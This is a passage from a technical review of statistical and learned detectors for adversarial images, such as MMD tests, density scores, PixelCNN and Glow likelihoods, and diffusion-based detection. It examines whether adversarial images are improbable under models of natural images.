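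Gao and colleagues also built MMD tests on two features that detectors of single adversarial images often use. One is local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates the number of directions in which the data around an image vary. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from a class average, adjusted for how much that class usually varies. Both tests raised false alarms on clean images far more than 5% of the time, so the team dropped them from the remaining comparisons.

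They explained that these features react to any perturbation. But sensitivity alone shouldn't cause these false alarms, because a permutation test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate however sensitive the features are, as long as both clean batches go through the same fixed calculation. Some step in computing the features may have treated the two batches differently. Whatever the cause, if these tests had been run only on adversarial batches, their alarms would have looked like successful detections.

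### Smaller batches and weaker attacks

The next problem was that the test lost power on smaller batches. In *USAD*, the power of the MMD test on penultimate-layer features fell from 91% for batches of 100 adversarial images to 78% for 50 and 59% for 20. *USAD* attributes this to MMD mainly measuring whether the centre of the features has moved, while attacks also change how widely the features spread. In the paper's plot of batches by both quantities, clean and adversarial batches overlapped heavily in MMD but separated clearly in spread.

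They proposed two new statistics. Variance discrepancy compares the spread of the two batches. With a Gaussian kernel, every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the spread of a batch is

V = 1 − (average similarity of two different images in the batch).

The variance discrepancy is the squared difference between the two spreads. It uses two of the three averages in the MMD formula and leaves out the third, the average similarity between clean and adversarial images. In the one-number example with ten bins, V is 0.9 for clean images and 0 for adversarial ones, so the variance discrepancy is 0.81.

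Because the variance discrepancy ignores the third average, it can miss a shift between two batches. If one batch lay entirely between 0.2 and 0.3 and the other entirely between 0.5 and 0.6, their spreads would be equal and the variance discrepancy would be zero, even though the batches share no images. MMD² would be 2, the largest value this kernel allows. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests adding MMD to the test where such shifts matter.

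The other statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, compares how the two batches' features respond to noise. For each image, it passes several copies with different random noise through the classifier and computes a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies across the copies and which features vary together. It then uses MMD to compare the two batches' matrices. The rationale is that adversarial images tend to sit near the classifier's decision boundary, where a small disturbance can have a large effect.

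The full method combines the two statistics, weighting them by how much each varies among clean batches and how much they vary together. A permutation test on the combined value keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%.

The table shows the share of batches that each test flagged. All the adversarial images came from PGD with a budget of 4/255, half the usual size, against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. MMD-DUAL is a recent test that combines several kernels.

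| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images | 50 images, 60% of them clean | 50 images, 80% of them clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | 49% | 83% | 20% | 5% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75% | 98% | 100% | 27% | 7% |
| Noise response alone | 49% | 83% | 100% | 14% | 7% |
| Spread alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Spread and noise response combined | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 35% |

The combined test can detect adversarial images in batches of 10, a size at which SAMMD misses most batches. Almost all of this improvement comes from the spread test. The noise-response test is weaker than MMD-DUAL at 10 and 20 images, and adding it to the spread test makes detection worse in mixed batches. With 10 adversarial images among 40 clean ones, power drops from 78% to 35%. SAMMD and MMD-DUAL detect these mixed batches only slightly more often than the 5% expected from false alarms alone. On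 all-clean batches, all five tests raised alarms about 4% to 6% of the time.

(The paper also compares two other multi-kernel tests, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE. In one table MMD-FUSE has perfect power on 50 adversarial images and MMDAgg has 91%. In another table, for what appears to be the same setting, the figures are the other way round, so their ranking is best left aside.)

With batches of 50, the combined test also reached nearly perfect power on AutoAttack, BIM, C&W and FGSM at budgets of 4/255 or more. The experiments included budgets as small as 1/255, where an attack changes each colour value by at most one level of an ordinary image file, but the claim of near-perfect detection doesn't cover budgets below 4/255.

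These results also set a lower bound on the TV between single images. A test that flags nearly every adversarial batch of 10 and only 5% of clean ones implies a TV of at least about 0.95 between batches. The formula for batches in the previous section then gives a TV of at least 0.26 between single images. SAMMD's 29% on the same images would give a lower bound of only about 0.03, because it is a weaker test. A TV of 0.26 guarantees only that some detector could judge single images with 63% accuracy.

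A flagged batch may also contain clean images, and the test doesn't identify which images the attacker altered. *USAD* suggests ranking images by how much each contributes to the result, so that someone can examine the most suspicious first. The paper offers no guarantee for this ranking, since its false-alarm guarantee covers only whole batches.

### When the features come from the attacked classifier

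Both SAMMD and the *USAD* tests use features from the network that the attacker set out to fool. That network computes its label from the penultimate-layer features in a simple final step, so an attack that changes the label has to change those features. The tests may therefore detect only that the attack worked.

This goes too far as an objection to the set-level claim, because changing every image's features need not change their distribution. Suppose a dataset holds equal numbers of cats and dogs, and an attack gives each cat the features of a typical dog and vice versa. Every predicted label would be wrong, but the features as a set would have the same distribution as before, so no test on them could detect the attack. Real attacks evidently do change the distribution. When Gao and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, clean images formed clusters by class, and these clusters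 largely disappeared in the adversarial images.

A permutation test keeps its false-alarm rate whichever network supplies the features, as long as the features are fixed and the clean and suspect images are otherwise comparable. Any difference in the features must come from a difference in the images, so finding one is enough to establish the set-level claim for the attack, perturbation budget and classifier tested.

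However, neither test shows that the images are strange. *USAD* attributes the change in spread to images being pushed off the data manifold, but a difference in spread is not evidence of that. In the one-number example, the variance discrepancy is 0.81 even though the single-image claim is false. A simpler explanation for PGD is that it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which could drive the features to extreme values and widen their spread in this network, whether or not the image has become improbable as a photograph.

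Gao and colleagues attacked one network and took the features from another, using ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34. SAMMD still worked, including on small sets, so the difference isn't confined to the features of the network under attack. But they attributed the result to transferability, the tendency of images that fool one network to fool others. The two networks shared a design and had learned the same ten classes from the same photographs, so an attack on one probably disturbed the other in similar ways. A more demanding experiment would take its features from a network that labels the adversarial images correctly. If the test still separated the two sets, the difference could not be just a by-product of fooling the network that supplied the features.

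## Can a detector recognise a single adversarial image?

A two-sample test gives one result for a whole batch of images, but a security filter has to classify each image as it arrives. Researchers have proposed many detectors for this since 2017, each based on an assumption about how adversarial images differ from clean ones. Some detectors are trained on both kinds of image. They can use any difference between the two, so their success supports only the set-level claim. Others model clean images and flag whatever is unusual. These come closer to testing the single-image claim, because the researcher decides what counts as unusual before seeing an attack.

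### Networks trained on both kinds of image

The weakest assumption is that attacks leave some regular trace that a network can learn. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained a simple binary classifier on clean images and attacked copies of them. They used the classifier's output as the suspicion score and reported an accuracy above 99%.

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to the middle of an image classifier, so its input was intermediate features instead of pixels. The classifier was a 32-layer network with 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They froze it and trained the detector on 45,000 photographs and an attacked copy of each. The attacks were FGSM, an iterative version of it, and DeepFool, which steps repeatedly towards the nearest decision boundary. The detector's accuracy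 was above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for those that pushed it below 10%. Detection accuracy above 90% implies a TV of at least 0.8.

They also tried ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The detector reached at least 85% accuracy on every attack except the weakest setting of an iterative attack limited in Euclidean distance, where it did no better than guessing. But a detector trained on the same attack at three times the budget recognised the weaker version with 78% accuracy. So there was a difference to find, corresponding to a TV of about 0.56 or more, and the first detector had failed to learn it. (The test set had only 500 photographs, so these figures are approximate.)

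Carlini and Wagner rebuilt several of these detectors in 2017. They confirmed that the trained networks caught nearly all FGSM and JSMA images. On MNIST, Gong's detector also caught 98% of C&W images. The results on CIFAR-10 were much worse:

| Detector, tested on C&W images from CIFAR-10 | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on pixels | 70% | 40% | 0.30 |
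| Network trained on intermediate features | 81% | 28% | 0.53 |
| Linear classifier on compressed first-layer values | 56% | 40% | 0.16 |

The last column is the difference between the two rates. The pixel detector's 70% and 40% mean that TV is at least 0.30 for this attack on this classifier. Since all three rows concern the same attack and dataset, we can use the highest bound, which is 0.53.

The selection problem alone gives a higher bound of 0.915 for an attack that always succeeds, because the classifier was right on 91.5% of clean images.

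The 70% result does not support the single-image claim. The pixel detector flags a region that contains 40% of all clean photographs, so it is hardly unusual for an image to fall there.

One detector from that period, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, did find adversarial images where clean ones are practically absent. It used principal component analysis, which ranks directions in pixel space by how much the images vary along them. Adversarial MNIST digits had unusually high values along the last directions, where clean digits hardly vary at all. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the margins of the images, which are almost always black in clean digits but contain faint grey specks after an attack. A single adversarial digit can therefore be recognised, but only because of the dataset's black margins. The same comparison on CIFAR-10 showed no detectable difference.

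### Patterns in spatial frequencies

Fourier-domain detectors, which Harder and colleagues proposed in 2021, assume that a perturbation adds fine patterns that natural images lack. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to rapid ones. For a row of N pixels with values x(0) to x(N−1), the transform at frequency u is

F(u) = Σ x(n)·e^(−2πi·un/N),

and its size, |F(u)|, measures how strong that wave is. Take a row of eight pixels, all at mid-grey (0.5). Only F(0) is non-zero, and it equals 4. Now let an attacker brighten every second pixel by 8/255 and darken the others by the same amount. The strength at the highest frequency rises from 0 to 0.25, although no pixel has changed by more than 0.03.

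Lorenz, in *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, looked for such traces in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using two of the attacks that make up AutoAttack. The average perturbation showed no obvious pattern in pixel space, but the changes in frequency strength were systematic. He then attacked images that the classifier had labelled correctly and trained a detector, a standard classifier such as a random forest, on features of the clean and attacked versions. AutoAttack images were easy to detect. DeepFool and C&W images were harder to detect on a 32-pixel version of ImageNet, which has far more classes than CIFAR-10.

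Because the detector learned from both kinds of image, its success supports only the set-level claim.

### Density and distance in feature space

Several detectors test more directly whether adversarial images are unusual. Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed one in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). As the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, the method assumes that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of clean data. It takes the label t that the classifier gave to an image x and compares the image's features f(x) with those of the training images in that class:

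KDE(x) = average of exp(−|f(x) − f(s)|²/σ²), over all training images s with label t.

The kernel density estimate (KDE) uses a Gaussian kernel, as the MMD test does, so only training images with features similar to those of the tested image add much to the average. The detector flags images whose estimated density falls below a threshold.

This method, combined with another score described below, reached an AUROC of 0.9 or more in some cases, which implies a TV of at least 0.55. The clean set included images with random noise, so the detector was not just reacting to any change in the image.

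Carlini and Wagner found that the density score detected C&W images on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial image had a higher density than its original 80% of the time. For example, if the classifier labelled an attacked image of a cat "dog", the image's features were usually more typical of dogs than the original's had been of cats.

This contradicts the single-image claim in that feature space, but the set-level claim could still be true. If adversarial images tend to have unusually high densities, a detector could flag high densities instead of low ones. We can't infer how well this would work from the 80% figure, because it comes from comparing each image with its own original, which a real detector wouldn't have.

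Later work also found adversarial images in crowded parts of feature space. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) plotted a classifier's features in two dimensions and found that, for each label, the clean and adversarial clusters overlapped. The paper concludes that distance-based detection is hardly possible with these features, and presents a network trained to separate the clusters. The overlap is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist in the full feature space.

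Feinman's other score measures instability. It switches off random parts of the network (a technique called dropout), classifies the image many times, and calculates how much the outputs F vary:

U(x) = average of |F(x)|² − |average of F(x)|².

If every run gives the same output, U is zero. In the 2017 re-test, U detected 95% of C&W images on CIFAR-10, far more than the density score did. Carlini and Wagner give no false-positive rate for that figure, so it can't be converted into a bound on TV. U also has little to do with rarity, because a clean photograph near a decision boundary can produce unstable outputs too, however common such photographs are.

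**Local intrinsic dimensionality**, or LID, assumes that the data around an adversarial image spread out in more directions than the data around a clean one. Ma and colleagues proposed it as a detector in 2018. The usual estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from an image to its k nearest neighbours, in order:

LID(x) = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ/r_k)).

The dimension is estimated from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the search radius. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it in a plane. In many dimensions, almost all the neighbours are near the edge of the search region. If an image's ten nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the estimated dimension is 1.3. With distances of 9.1, 9.2 and so on up to 10, it is 21.5.

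Lorenz plotted the separate logarithms in this formula for clean and FGSM images from CIFAR-10, using a sample of 100. Relative to their more distant neighbours, the nearest neighbours of clean images were closer than those of FGSM images, as the assumption predicts. But LID can't show that an image lies in an empty region. Multiplying every distance by ten leaves the estimate unchanged, so an image with close neighbours and an image far from all others can have the same LID. The score tests an assumption about the shape of the neighbourhood, and is relevant only to the set-level claim.

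The **Mahalanobis distance**, which Lee and colleagues applied to this problem in 2018, assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that adversarial images fall outside all of these clouds. The score is

M(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Dividing by the features' usual variation makes a shift count much more in a feature that normally varies little. For example, if two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a shift of 1 adds 0.01 to the score in the first and 100 in the second.

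Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested this score on PGD images made from CIFAR-10 to attack a ResNet-18 classifier. He set the threshold to flag 5% of held-out clean images. The detector flagged 98% of the PGD images, so TV is at least about 0.93. Because the detector was fitted only to clean images, this is also evidence for a limited version of the single-image claim, namely that PGD images produce features in the attacked network that clean images rarely produce.

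Adversarial images may not be very unusual in themselves. Borji ran the same detector on photographs of house numbers, which show none of the ten objects in CIFAR-10, and it flagged only 70% of them. If the score measured how much a picture differs from the training photographs, the detector should have flagged the house numbers more often than slightly altered photographs of CIFAR-10 objects. The score seems to depend more on how much the attack has disturbed the network.

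### A threshold that flagged nearly everything

Borji also shows how a badly chosen threshold can produce a convincing result. His study mostly concerns images that have large, visible changes but are still classified correctly, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. But the same mistake in choosing a threshold could affect any detector.

One version of the Mahalanobis detector used a separate covariance matrix for each class instead of a shared one. Its threshold was chosen on the same clean images used to fit it. It flagged 100% of the altered images, including those optimised to evade a Mahalanobis detector, but it also flagged 77% of held-out clean images.

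With the intended false-positive rate of 5%, the lower bound on total variation distance (TV) would be 0.95, but with the true rates it is only 0.23. When Borji reset the threshold on held-out images, the detector still flagged 95% of the ordinary altered images but none of those designed to evade detection.

A likely cause is that the detector had to estimate too many numbers from too few images. The penultimate layer of a standard ResNet-18 has 512 features, so a covariance matrix contains about 131,000 separate numbers, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. A matrix fitted to so few images can overfit them, making any new photograph look far away. A shared matrix is less prone to this because it is fitted to images from all ten classes.

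Whether an image counts as "far from the training data" depends on how distance is measured as well as on the features. On the same heavily altered images, the shared-matrix detector flagged 100%, while a detector that compared the angles between feature vectors flagged none.

### Detectors in 2026

Recent detectors score well on attacks that defeated some early detectors, but which attacks are hard to detect depends on what the detector measures. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) took a method for finding backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a network during training) and applied it to adversarial images from CIFAR-10. With the same settings as in the backdoor experiments, the method reached an AUROC of 0.982 on PGD, 0.972 on AutoAttack, 0.888 on Square Attack and 0.880 on FGSM. These scores imply that the TV distance between clean and adversarial images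 is at least 0.81 for PGD and at least 0.51 for FGSM.

FGSM was among the easiest attacks to detect with the detectors of 2017, but here it is the hardest of the four. This may be because the new method examines the network's behaviour. PGD raises the loss much further than a single FGSM step, so it probably disturbs that behaviour more, even when both attacks change the pixels by equal amounts.

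A larger change is not always easier to detect, either. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports almost 100% detection for limited changes in Euclidean distance, but also some missed attacks with large budgets. The detector may flag images with a small margin, meaning that the winning class has only a small lead over the runner-up. That would explain the misses, because a large budget lets an attacker push an image well past the decision boundary. A detector that measured distance from clean images should catch such attacks more easily.

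Much of the current work concerns vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The best known, CLIP, turns images and sentences into vectors that researchers can compare directly. *GeoDetect* (2026) applied four older scores to these models' vectors: distance to the nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and LID. Nearest neighbours and LID did best on one version of CLIP, while Mahalanobis distance was slightly ahead on another model, ALBEF.

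*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) instead uses CLIP's scores for how similar an image is to a piece of text. Its detector compares the image with 70 general prompts in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food, and condenses the similarity scores into 43 numbers. Some describe the average and spread within each category. Others measure whether related prompts get similar scores, how far the scores are from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network trained on both clean and adversarial images turns these numbers into a suspicion score.

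They tested it on three sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10), with three versions of CLIP and five attacks: PGD, PGD with momentum, C&W, AutoAttack, and an attack that moves pixels around instead of changing their brightness. The pixel budget for PGD and AutoAttack was 0.04 of the brightness range (about 10/255) on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and 0.03 on STL-10. They trained a separate detector for each attack, and the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.9995 in all 45 combinations of dataset, model and attack. They report detection at a fixed false-positive rate only for PGD on CIFAR-10, where the detector caught 92.85% of adversarial images while flagging 5% of clean ones, which means TV is at least about 0.88.

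These figures are for attacks that ignored the detector. In a separate comparison, Vashagh and Razavi-Far generated new adversarial images for each detector, using attacks that took its score into account. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the AUROC was 0.824 for their method, 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.728 for kernel density and 0.684 for LID. Each detector faced a different adversarial distribution, so each AUROC gives a bound on a different TV. The bounds range from about 0.41 for their method to 0.20 for LID.

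A false-positive rate of 5% would also be too high for many practical uses. *USAD* gives the example of 1,000 images, 10 of them adversarial. At the rates above, the response-profile detector would catch about 9 of the 10 and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017 that papers report detection at a false-positive rate of 1%. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which looks for traces of attacks in a network's internal computation, follows that practice. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) aims for 2% and sets its threshold on separate clean images, which avoids the error in Borji's example.

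None of these rates shows which property of an image the detector relies on. On Tiny-ImageNet, with one version of CLIP, Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that the model's confidence in its predicted label was enough to reach an AUROC of at least 0.994 on all five attacks. When confidence alone works that well, the detector needs no information about whether the image is improbable. Confidence was less effective on STL-10, where its AUROC for PGD was only 0.674.

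They also retrained the detector with some of its 43 numbers left out, using PGD images from CIFAR-10 and a false-positive rate of 5%:

| Numbers the detector used | Adversarial images flagged |
|---|---|
| Category averages and spreads | 74.10% |
| The same, plus distance from clean responses | 76.45% |
| The same, plus agreement among related prompts | 83.95% |
| The same, plus stability under small changes | 88.25% |
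| All of them | 92.85% |

Each of the three middle rows adds one kind of measurement to the category figures. Adding distance from clean responses, the measurement closest to the single-image claim, improved detection by about 2 percentage points. Adding stability, which is how the model's responses change when the image is shifted or blurred, improved it by 14. The category figures may already contain some of the distance information, so the small gain doesn't show that distance is irrelevant. But most of the improvement came from stability, which can reveal an attack even if the image looks like an ordinary photograph.

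## Are adversarial images improbable under models of natural images?

The most direct test of the single-image claim is to fit a model to natural images and measure the probability it assigns to adversarial ones. Kernel density and Mahalanobis scores do this using a classifier's features, which an attack on that classifier necessarily changes. A generative model, which learns to produce new images like those in its training set, can do this using the pixels themselves, without relying on the classifier.

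### Ranking images by likelihood

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed in *PixelDefend* that adversarial images lie mostly in low-probability regions of the training distribution, regardless of the attack or classifier. They thought this was the main reason classifiers fail on these images, and compared it to training a network on MNIST digits and testing it on photographs of house numbers.

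Their model was a PixelCNN, which predicts each colour value of an image from the values before it, row by row. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so this product is extremely small. Researchers usually convert it to bits per dimension:

BPD = −log₂ p(x) / (number of colour values).

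A lower BPD means a more probable image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.0, which means the model gave their actual colour values a geometric mean probability of about 1/8. Small differences in BPD add up over an image's 3,072 colour values, so an increase from 3.0 to 4.5 divides the image's probability by 2^(1.5 × 3,072), or about 10^1387.

To judge one image, Song and colleagues ranked its probability among those of N training images:

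p-value = (T + 1)/(N + 1),

where T is the number of training images that are no more probable than the new one. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if T is 499, the p-value is 500/50,001, or 0.01. If the new image comes from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely, and a histogram of many such p-values is flat. A pile-up near zero means that the images are less probable than natural ones.

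Comparing new photographs with the model's training images could make any of them look improbable, as could Borji's badly chosen threshold. But the p-values of clean test images were almost uniform, so this effect was small here.

Song and colleagues attacked a ResNet with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and no attack could change a colour value by more than 8 of its 255 steps. They also included random noise of the same maximum size.

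| Images | Classifier's accuracy | p-values under the PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test images | 92% | Almost uniform |
| Random noise | 87% | Very low |
| FGSM | 15% | Clearly shifted towards zero |
| BIM | 0% | Clearly shifted towards zero |
| DeepFool | 6% | Shifted, but harder to detect |
| C&W | 0% | Shifted, but harder to detect |

In some respects this is better evidence than a trained detector can give. The PixelCNN was not trained on attacked images, so it could not have learned patterns specific to one attack. It also assigns probabilities only to the 256 whole-number brightness levels of an image file, so fractional pixel values can't explain the result.

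However, the table doesn't show a close link between improbability and error. The C&W attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero but shifted the p-values less than random noise did, and the noise reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Why noise scores so badly

Song and colleagues found that 9,874 of 10,000 noisy images had a BPD above 4.5, compared with 175 of 10,000 clean ones. The TV between noisy and clean images is therefore at least about 0.97. The classifier still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly. So a very low probability under the PixelCNN is a sign that something has altered the image, but not necessarily an attack.

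The noisy images were almost bound to score badly, because the noise moves each colour value by a random whole number from −8 to 8. Specifying one of these 17 equally likely values takes log₂ 17, or 4.09, bits. Apart from a small correction for values that would go past black or white, no model can average less than 4.09 BPD on these images, even if it is trained only on them. A perfect model of noisy images would thus give them a lower probability than the PixelCNN gives clean photographs. Likelihood largely reflects how predictable an image is, not whether it belongs to the distribution.

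Song and colleagues responded to the noise result by arguing that tolerance of noise comes from the classifier, not the data. They described a modified classifier that gives a random label to any image with a BPD of 4.5 or more. It would be right on about 90.6% of clean images, close to the original's 92%, but on only 11% of noisy ones. They are right that accuracy on clean images doesn't determine how a classifier treats improbable ones. But improbability alone doesn't predict an error either, since two classifiers with similar test scores can treat the same improbable images so differently.

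(The paper's title refers to a defence that moves each image back towards higher probability before classifying it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, with a budget of about 8/255.)

### Classifiers built from models of images

If adversarial images lie off the data manifold, a classifier that checks how probable an image is within each class ought to resist them. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, used this idea to test what they called the "off-manifold" conjecture. A generative classifier models the images of each class y and chooses the class with the highest

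p(x | y) · p(y),

where p(y) is how common the class is. Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat comes out as "dog". It must then be more probable as a dog than as a cat. With an accurate model, this can happen only if the picture is ambiguous or if it is improbable as either animal, and in the second case a density threshold should catch it.

Li and colleagues built their class models from variational autoencoders, which generate an image from a short list of numbers (64 for an MNIST digit). They tried two density scores. One rejects an image if p(x) is too low, and the other if the joint probability of the image and its predicted label is too low. A third score doesn't use density and instead checks whether the classifier's output probabilities are unusual for the predicted label. They set each threshold to flag 5% of clean training images, so the false-positive rate on new images may have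 been higher.

On MNIST, the generative classifiers were over 98% accurate on clean digits and generally withstood attacks better than ordinary networks. However, PGD with a budget of 0.3 still reduced the accuracy of four versions to between 2.3% and 29.7%. The density scores detected attacks with budgets of 0.3 (about 77/255) or more, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is already obvious at 0.3.

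Many of the C&W digits that fooled the generative classifiers were ambiguous, halfway between the original digit and the wrong one. This fits the conjecture, because the attacker had to change what the picture showed. But the density scores did worst at about the setting where C&W succeeded most often, while the score that ignores density caught over 95% of C&W images at every setting. C&W stops when the wrong class is barely ahead, so the output probabilities are unusual no matter how common the image is.

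When given all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs, two of the generative classifiers labelled fewer than half of the clean images correctly. Li and colleagues therefore used a simpler task, telling aeroplanes from frogs, on which accuracy was above 90%. Attacks with a budget of 0.1, or about 26/255, often succeeded and visibly distorted the images, but the density scores failed to detect them.

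This failure could mean either that the attacked images lay close to the manifold or that the model estimated the manifold poorly. The second is more plausible, given that people could see the distortion. Li and colleagues also suspected the model, in particular its pixel-by-pixel measure of error. When they modelled the features of a standard image classifier instead, one of the density scores worked much better on the full ten-class task. However, the density then described features that a network had learned for classification rather than the images themselves.

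They also designed an attack on the classifier and the detector together. It lowered the detection rate but fooled the classifier less often, so it didn't defeat both at once.

### Unfamiliar images with a higher likelihood

In 2018 a more basic problem came to light. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow turns images into Gaussian noise through reversible steps, so that researchers can calculate an exact density for any image. They then gave it pictures from elsewhere:

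| Images | Average BPD |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| A single constant colour | 0.589 |

Fewer bits per dimension means higher probability, so the model assigned higher probability to house numbers than to the animals and vehicles it was trained on, and the highest to a blank image. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between house numbers and CIFAR-10 test images amounts to a factor of about 10^994 in probability for a whole image. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. When a model was trained on house numbers instead, it did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 images.

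A PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. PixelDefend's p-value test flags only images with unusually low probability, so house numbers would tend to get high p-values and pass as natural. Song and colleagues had already remarked that perturbations that lower the probability are easier to detect than ones that raise it.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to contrast. House-number photographs have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs, but their pixel values vary less around those averages. A one-dimensional example shows why lower variance raises the likelihood. Under a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the log density at x is −x²/2 plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, data from that Gaussian have an average log density of −0.5, while data from a different distribution with the same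 mean and a variance of 0.25 have a higher average, −0.125.

They derived the same prediction for a simplified version of Glow and tested it by pulling colour values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both datasets. Washing out a photograph therefore makes it more probable under such a model without making it more natural.

### The densest point in a high-dimensional Gaussian

The model that assigned higher density to images of house numbers never generated any. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that this is possible because a region in a high-dimensional space can have high density but so little volume that its total probability is close to zero.

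A Gaussian with 3,072 independent dimensions, each with variance 1, centred on an all-grey image, has its highest density at that image. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so its distance is close to √3,072, or 55.4, and rarely differs from that by more than 2. The density at the centre is e^1536, or about 10^667, times the density at a typical sample. Yet nobody drawing from this Gaussian would ever see anything like the plain grey image, because all 3,072 values would have to fall near their means at once.

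Density measures images per unit of volume, and there is so little volume near the centre that even an enormous density there yields no images. A point can therefore have a high density and still be unlike anything in the distribution, which makes the phrase "where natural images are rare" in the single-image claim ambiguous.

The 2019 paper's remedy is to flag images whose probability is unusual in either direction. Its test statistic is

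|average of −log p(x) over the tested images − average of −log p(x) over the training images|,

and the threshold comes from repeating the calculation on random draws of held-out clean images. The tested batch can be a single image. This two-sided test detected the unfamiliar images in several cases where plain likelihood had failed. Its success also varied drastically from one kind of generative model to another on the same pair of datasets, which is awkward if one hopes to learn something about the images.

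The test can also miss unusual images because it reduces each image to one number. In the Gaussian example, a point whose first value is 55.4 and whose other 3,071 values are zero lies at the typical distance from the centre, so it has typical density and passes the test. But no sample would contain a value 55 standard deviations from the mean. An adversarial image with an ordinary BPD could likewise be far from anything a camera would produce.

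### Diffusion models

Newer work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, the model receives a mixture of a clean image x and random noise z,

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z,

and learns to estimate z. The number α sets how much of the image survives. From the estimated noise, one can work out the score, which is the gradient of the log density. It gives the direction in which a small change to the image would raise its probability fastest, and how fast. At a given noise level, the score is approximately the estimated noise divided by −√(1 − α).

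The score is the slope of the log density, not its height. In the Gaussian example it equals −x, so its length is 55.4 for a typical sample and zero at the centre. A steep slope is therefore normal, and an unusually gentle one can be a sign that the input is atypical.

In 2023 Zhang and colleagues built a detector on the expected perturbation score, which averages an image's scores over many levels of added noise. The detector uses MMD to compare the resulting vector with those of clean images. With a single suspect image and a kernel that gives 1 for identical inputs, only one of the three averages in the MMD formula can vary between suspects, namely the average similarity between the suspect's vector and the clean vectors. The comparison works like a kernel density estimate for slopes. A high MMD means that the density around the image changes in an unusual way, which can happen whether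 the density itself is high or low.

*USAD* reports that one detector based on diffusion models is vulnerable to attackers who use diffusion models themselves.

The most explicit claim about manifolds comes from Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*. They ran a diffusion model backwards to turn each image into noise, then forwards to turn the noise back into an image. The idea was that clean images would return in good order and adversarial ones would come back with a recognisable pattern. They did this to 10,000 clean images and 10,000 successful adversarial ones for each attack, and trained an ordinary image classifier on 80% of the results to tell the two kinds apart. These are some of their figures for ImageNet, with the implied bound on TV:

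| Attack | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged | TV is at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 95.0% | 8.7% | 0.86 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 96.4% | 3.8% | 0.93 |
| C&W | 90.1% | 12.4% | 0.78 |

Detecting PGD at a budget as small as 1/255 is impressive. Lorenz and colleagues call the results compelling evidence that adversarial images lie off the manifold the diffusion model has learned. But they trained their detector on both clean and adversarial images, so its accuracy supports only the set-level claim. They did not measure how far an image lies from the manifold, for example by checking whether adversarial images change more than clean ones when converted to noise and back.

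Their own comparisons also suggest that the diffusion model wasn't essential. On CIFAR-10, their detector was 95.4% accurate on PGD images, while a detector that uses spatial frequencies and no diffusion model was 97.3% accurate.

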